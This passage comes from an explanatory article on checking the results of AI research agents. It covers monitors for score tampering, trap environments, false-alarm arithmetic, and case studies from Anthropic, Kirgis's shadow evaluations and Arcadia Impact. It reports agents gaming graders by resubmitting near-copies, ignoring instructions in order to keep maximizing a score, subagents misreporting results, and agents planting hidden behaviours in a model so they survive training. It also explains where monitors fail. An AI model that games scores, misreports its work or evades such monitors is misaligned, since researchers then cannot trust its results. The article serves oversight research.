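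Rules can only detect kinds of manipulation that someone has already defined. Kezendirane also scripted 30 runs with a kind of manipulation that neither the rules nor the prompts named. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but never flagged them, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. The small model flagged all 30 runs under one prompt, but its explanations described things that had not happened. So a language model can summarize a log well enough to help a human reviewer and still give the wrong verdict, or give the right verdict with a false explanation.

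### Better evidence, and earlier

A monitor that reads only the agent's side of a session misses what the evaluator received and where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this missing information on 60 tasks. They recorded which files passed from the agent to the evaluator, what the agent accessed over the network and which process produced the score. Their system, BenchShield, gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right in 121, or 96 percent. It flagged 50 of the 60 runs that replayed a known exploit and certified none as clean. It also flagged three of the 84 honest runs. A language model given only the task, the agent's log and the final outcome was right 36 percent of the time.

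The difference would probably be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers chose ones where an advance inspection could not settle whether the agent had cheated. But the extra evidence is cheap, at $5 to $10 per run for the full audit. The structural part of the check takes less than two minutes and uses no language model.

A monitor can also step in while the agent is working. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the log as it grew and send the agent feedback when it found a violation. When the agent tried to finish, the system kept the session open until the monitor had read the rest of the log, so the agent could still make corrections. Across 60 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the average number of violations left at the end was 14.9 without the monitor and 9.4 with it, a drop of 36.8 percent.

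This figure covers much more than tampering. The 14 violation types include invented citations and inflated claims of novelty, and citation and reporting faults accounted for 198 of the 328-violation reduction. The reduction was largest in open-ended projects that end in a paper and smaller in tasks with a fixed score, which are closer to training recipes. In eight pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one, mostly because the live monitor had missed them.

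Siow and colleagues counted the violations with a slower version that reads finished logs. One model proposes violations, and a second model checks them and looks for others. Measured against expert annotations of 60 logs, this version had 87.1 percent precision, 83.3 percent recall and an F1 of 85.2 percent. That F1 isn't directly comparable with the 64.88 on HackBench, where a monitor has to name exact commands and most logs contain only one. The slower version also found at least one violation in 299 of 300 other runs. When nearly every run is flagged, a laboratory can't use the flags alone to decide which runs to examine first, so reports of altered scoring need a separate category from reports of exaggerated prose.

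In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant opportunities to cheat and automatically record whether an agent takes them, so nobody has to read logs. For example, they put the solution to a word game in a file and flagged any agent that opened it. A laboratory could similarly put a file of false test answers in an agent's workspace. However, an agent might open such a file out of curiosity, and a trap detects only the kind of cheating it was built for. Roth and colleagues used text games, so the rates of cheating they found may not apply to research. When agents remembered earlier games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so after one confirmed case a laboratory should recheck the other trials from the same session.

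### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose 2 percent of runs involve tampering, and a monitor detects 95 percent of those cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 involve tampering and the monitor catches 19. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest runs. Of the 68 flagged runs, only 19 are real cases:

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28 percent

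A laboratory that deleted every flagged run would discard more than two honest results for each false one. The monitor is still useful because reviewers have to read only 68 runs instead of 1,000, and the 932 runs it passed include only one case of tampering.

In the next table, only one assumption changes at a time. The lowest false-alarm rate is that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in RH-Detect, and the highest is that of GPT-5 Nano in the same paper. The detection rate stays at 95 percent.

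| Runs with tampering, per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 19 | 22 | 46% |
| 20 | 35.3% | 19 | 346 | 5% |
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

The last row is relevant to the best results of a search, because successful tampering raises the score and so should be more common among the top trials than in the search as a whole. If it were ten times as common there, 83 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

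A second check can also remove many false alarms, especially if it uses different evidence. Two language models that read the same log may misunderstand the same command. Recomputing the score with a clean scorer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the log, so a flag from one model plus a mismatch between the reported and recomputed scores is much stronger evidence of tampering than flags from two models.

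### Every run or only the finalists

The hash comparison, the list of edits and a structural check like BenchShield's should be part of every run. They take seconds or minutes, need no language model and give the same result each time. The harness should also log every refused attempt to write to a protected file and regularly compare its results file with the cluster's list of jobs.

Recomputing the score of every Parameter Golf trial could increase the GPU time of the search by up to 50 percent. It makes more sense to recompute a score only when a trial is about to become the new best, before other agents build on it. For the 36 improvements in the Carnegie Mellon run, this would have taken at most 48 GPU-hours, about 2 percent of what the 900 trials could have used. Training times can't be recomputed from an artifact, so a new best time in CIFAR-10 Airbench96 would need a fresh run timed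 by the outside clock.

Tests on new data and full readings of the log should be reserved for the finalists. Auditing all 1,197 trials at $5 to $10 each would cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000, and people would then have to investigate dozens of flags, most of them probably false. Auditing ten finalists would cost at most $100, and a person could read the important parts of each log even if the monitor had flagged nothing.

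The laboratory should also have people read a small random sample of the other logs, including some that the monitor passed. Without this sample, the laboratory can't estimate how much tampering the monitor misses or how many honest runs it flags, and the 2, 95 and 5 percent in the calculation above remain guesses.

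## What a verified score does and does not establish

If no agent could touch the evaluator, new runs of the finalists match their search scores, and the logs contain no sign of tampering, then the score establishes how one piece of code performed on one set of machines. People usually want it to support a broader claim, and they may have any of five in mind.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the score |
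|---|---|
| This code got this score | The frozen code, data and evaluator, and a rerun that agrees |
| It beats the baseline | A baseline measured in the same way and tuned with similar care |
| The gain carries over to other settings | Tests on data, machines or models that nobody used to choose the winner |
| The agent's explanation is right | Experiments that change the supposed cause and nothing else |
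| The result is new | A search of earlier work, including what the agent read or trained on |

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, a recipe may work everywhere even though the agent misunderstood why it works, and a new idea may perform worse than an old one.

### Where the 38.7 percent came from

The largest gain in the Carnegie Mellon study was on NanoChat-D12, where the CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. Most of the increase came from one discovery about the local software.

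Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. The starting recipe repeats the pattern SSSL through its 12 layers, so nine short layers (S) look back over half of the context and three long layers (L) use all of it. On the study's machines, the short windows added time even though they involve less arithmetic, because the fast attention routine worked only for the long layers and the short layers used a slower routine.

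In trial 007, an agent assigned to systems work diagnosed this and made all 12 layers long. Later agents spent the time saved on more training data, raising the data ratio (training tokens per model parameter) from 12 to 100 and then to 130.

| Trial | Change | CORE | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 007 | Full-context attention in every layer | 0.1695 | 12% |
| 020 | More training data | 0.2029 | 53% |
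| 024 and 025 | More data again, with schedule changes | 0.2241 | 34% |
| 156 | A learned bias for each token in the vocabulary | 0.2244 | Under 1% |

The 38.7 percent figure correctly compares two recipes under the same 90-minute limit, apart from the noise of single runs. But it is weak evidence of how much the agents would have gained over a well-tuned baseline.

The attention problem was already known. An early-2026 copy of nanochat's training script, *nanochat / scripts /base_train.py*, prints "Your GPU utilization will be terrible" and recommends the all-long pattern if the recipe uses short windows and a fast library called Flash Attention 3 is unavailable. A later copy, *nanochat-train / scripts /base_train.py*, contains the same advice. The agents may have started from a different version, but if theirs printed this warning, the log of the first run already contained the most important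 diagnosis of the search.

The starting recipe's training run was also short. The script normally calculates the number of training steps from the data ratio (tokens per parameter), so training stops after that much text even if most of the 90 minutes is left. With fast attention, a 12-layer nanochat model trains at its usual length in about five minutes on eight GPUs. The final recipe used almost eleven times as many tokens per parameter as the first, so the two recipes probably used very different amounts of computing time under the same time limit.

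In the early-2026 script, the window pattern and the data ratio are both command-line options. A fair baseline for the agents would be a person who sets the pattern to L and lengthens the run until it nearly fills the 90 minutes. Ning and colleagues report no such run, so the score it would have reached is unknown. The agents' lead would be 10.6 percent if the baseline matched trial 020's score of 0.2029, but only about 0.1 percent if it reached 0.2241.

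The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. CORE counts guessing as 0, so relative gains look large when scores are low. If all the questions had four options, 0.1618 would correspond to 37.1 percent correct answers and 0.2244 to 41.8 percent, a relative rise of 13 percent. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* gives GPT-2's score as 0.2565, so the agents covered about two-thirds of the distance from their starting recipe to GPT-2.

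Whether the gain carries over to another laboratory depends on that laboratory's software. H100s support Flash Attention 3, so the slow path probably came from how the study's environment was set up. A laboratory with the library installed would not have this slowdown, and the all-long pattern could even make its runs slower. The longer run is more likely to help elsewhere, but it takes more computing time.

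The agents claimed that faster attention made room for more data, which raised the score. This is plausible but only partly tested. Trial 007 isolates the attention change at the old data ratio, where it added 0.0077. The agents did not test the original attention with as much data as fits into 90 minutes. If the first recipe finished early, there was already room for some of the extra data, and the attention change explains less of the gain. Two or three runs of each version would settle this, at no more than 12 GPU-hours per run.

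Ning and colleagues found no invention comparable to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and write that their agents "combine and transfer known techniques". The record supports this modest claim. Still, the agents noticed a slow component, replaced it and worked out how to use the time saved, all without human help. The result would have been useful to a group with the same misconfigured software.

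### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search, run at Anthropic, for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in language models. Examples include deception (stating things the model internally represents as false) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each behavior has public benchmarks, so an evaluator can score an attempted fix.

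For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model, with about 30 minutes on one GPU per attempt. A separate evaluator loaded the trained weights and tested them on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark it computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

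gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a very low share on one benchmark pulled it down sharply. Shares of 80, 80 and 5 percent have an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of only 32 percent. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in math, general knowledge or instruction-following.

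| Failure | Gap closed | Size of the larger test model | Human ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× | 6 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2× | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | 1.8× | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× | None |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× | 1 |
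| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× | None |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× | None |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× | 4 |

The best evidence comes from tests outside the search. Each failure had an additional hidden benchmark that the agents didn't know about and that the operating system blocked them from accessing. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden results to choose one method per failure for further testing. Those methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

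The last test used Petri, a tool that acts out adversarial scenarios over several turns to provoke bad behavior. No methods had been selected using Petri, so its results were free of selection bias, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. This is much stronger evidence that the gain carries over than anything in the NanoChat run. The gain carried over partly because the search used a variety of benchmarks; searches that optimized only one did not produce results that generalized.

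The team also paid 28 researchers to compete. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents would cost roughly $130 in model use, compared with $1,200 for a researcher who used all eight hours at $150 an hour.

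On deception, the agents' best method scored 20 percent higher than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But each person got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 measured attempts. The result therefore doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people who can also run experiments, and Chen's team doesn't treat it as a direct comparison. The team suggests that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

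Another experiment gives some evidence on the value of human guidance. The team gave 30 new runs one human idea each as a starting point and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both had read the same survey of human-written research, so even the runs without an assigned idea had human ideas to work from.

Chen's harness also collects evidence on whether the stated method is the real one. Before training, each agent writes a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The harness freezes the paper before any result is known, and a monitor rejects it if the code does something materially different. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterward. But a prediction made in advance can come true for another reason, so the papers don't prove that the stated mechanism caused the gain.

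Most of the winning approaches were not new. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed one published recipe, and on power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, a standard technique. When the team accepted only methods that a language-model judge considered novel, the winner's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy, where the human ideas had scored 36, and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, where they had scored 41. One of the two more novel methods did much better on Petri than the ordinary winner, and the other did worse. A language model's novelty rating is weak evidence, since the judge may not know the closest earlier work.

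The benchmarks are still stand-ins for behavior in real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo. They also measured only a few capabilities, so a method may have damaged others.

In an early trial on a production-grade model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. This closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

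An earlier Anthropic study shows why such tests matter. Nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a score of 1 means the strong model does as well as one trained on correct answers. On new kinds of task, the best method scored 0.94 in math but only 0.47 in code, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports, and the gain vanished in production.

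### Two questions without one

Two experiments published in July 2026 left the agent to decide what would count as success, which Chen's agents never had to do. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, with different software around it.

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public. Researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. The question from one paper was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The question from the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for GPUs.

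The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They also provided a script to regenerate every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The problems were in the choice of experiments and the conclusions, so a rerun could have confirmed every number in the papers. The persona agent had hand-picked the traits it tested. The other agent tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

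Both agents began with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable but abandoned them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a direction after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed the search, although 110 hours remained. When reviews criticized the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

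A repeat of the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software produced much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset to test on, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also had co-authors with other views, and they published the reviews. Before the experiments, their collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30 percent, so two rejections were not very surprising. The rejections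 are evidence about mid-2026 agents on two hard questions, and a newer model could do better.

Anthropic found that the model outdid experienced researchers when people had supplied the benchmarks, yet the same model produced poor research when it had to choose the data, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognize a dead end. The harnesses and subjects also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that success on scored tasks is a poor guide to success on unscored ones.

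How much this matters for AI research as a whole depends on how much of the work has a score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by two of Kirgis's co-authors, applies Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If half of the work becomes a hundred times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole job is only about twice as fast. The essay leaves open how much progress depends on the slow half.

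### When the score misses the purpose

Even a task with a good evaluator depends on a human judgment that the metric represents the goal. Badkur calls this "research-evaluator legitimacy" and distinguishes it from whether the evaluator runs correctly. Badkur argues that more computing power and more agents improve the search and its execution but do less to establish that the metric is the right one, and supports this with a formal argument about which kinds of constraint survive when systems are combined. Even without that formal argument, nine hundred trials against the wrong metric give no more reason to trust it than one trial does.

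In NanoChat-D12, for example, a reader can't tell from the score which purpose it is meant to serve. CORE under a time limit is a sensible measure if the purpose is to produce the best 12-layer model in 90 minutes. If the purpose is to make training cheaper, the result may be misleading, because the final recipe trains on far more data.

In Anthropic's earlier study, one agent noticed that the most common answer in math tasks was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher. The strong model could then score well without anyone learning how a weak supervisor can guide it, which was the purpose of the research.

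Safety scores have a similar gap, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing most requests, including harmless ones. The capability checks in Chen's main experiments covered math, knowledge and instruction-following. For larger models, the team added checks to reject methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware that it was being tested.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI systems can do, because they favor tasks that people can specify precisely, grade automatically and run cheaply. An agent may do valuable work that doesn't raise any available score. In the shadow evaluations, for instance, the persona agent found that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a result that a reviewer thought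 potentially interesting.

### Research with no automatic evaluator

One response is to use a language model as the judge. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, has tried this and studied what its agents did. In each run, four to six Claude agents submit findings over about 16 hours, and a leaderboard ranks a couple of hundred submissions.

The most open-ended task asked agents to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who use it. A language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the grader scored, noticed that its scores varied at random, and resubmitted the same text hoping for a higher score by chance. When the researchers told them to do better science, the agents mostly kept following the original instruction to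 maximize the score.

A second run with a different model went similarly. In both runs, the agents calculated Claude's share of the code changes in Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, and used it as their main evidence. Anyone can verify that number, but it measures who writes the code and is only weak evidence of whether researchers have adopted Claude's opinions. The task had also fixed the conclusion in advance, which the team thinks may have encouraged the agents to misbehave.

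The team's most successful run accidentally had no useful score. Agents had to install a hidden behavior in a model so that it would survive further training. Their first attempts already reached the top of the scale, so the leaderboard couldn't measure further improvement. The agents built harder tests of their own and used them to improve the method, and a repeat of the run went much the same way. This fits the suspicion that a noisy score can be worse than none. But it is only one task, with a clear technical goal that agents could test for themselves, so it doesn't show that agents generally do better without a score.

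Arcadia Impact's researchers also found the runs hard to judge. They thought one run had gone well until they looked more closely and found that an agent had submitted more than ten near-copies to exploit noise. They dismissed another run entirely, although it contained stretches of real work. The agents' descriptions of their own work became hard to understand over long runs.

The team's best tool is a check-in that copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and prompts the copy to state its goal. Another model then rates how well the answer and the agent's behavior match the researchers' intent. The answers were often frank, but they are self-reports, and asking an agent about its goals may change how it describes them. A reviewer should therefore compare each answer with what the agent submitted.

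AI reviewers of finished papers have not solved the problem either. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, while an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance all four times the agents used it. The stricter reviewer agreed with the human experts on many specific faults. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. A laboratory has to include good papers in the test to find out whether a reviewer can recognize them.

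Some of the work can be checked from outside even without an automatic evaluator. Before the run, people can write down what evidence would change their minds and which data would be a fair test. The harness can record all experiments and rerun the code behind each number. Experts then have to decide whether the numbers support the conclusion. Their time is expensive, and Kirgis and colleagues spent days reviewing each paper, so a laboratory can't have experts review hundreds of submissions this way.

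### Before acting on a result

The right question depends on what the reader wants to do with the result.

| Decision | What to ask | A practical way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Use the recipe | Does the problem it fixes exist on our machines? | Run the old and new recipes there, with the old one properly tuned |
| Build more research on it | Did the stated cause produce the gain? | Remove that one change and repeat the runs |
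| Cite it as evidence that AI can do research | Who chose the question, the metric and the baseline, and was the idea already known? | Read the task description and the closest earlier work |
| Release a model because of it | What harm could the score fail to show? | Use tests that played no part in the search, and have people examine the model |

For NanoChat-D12, two full runs would be enough to decide whether to use the recipe, and they would take at most 24 GPU-hours. If the gain fails to appear, the laboratory has lost an afternoon. Releasing a model because a deception benchmark improved is riskier, since the mistake may be discovered only after people have relied on the model. That decision needs evidence from settings that resemble the intended use, even when every benchmark score is correct.
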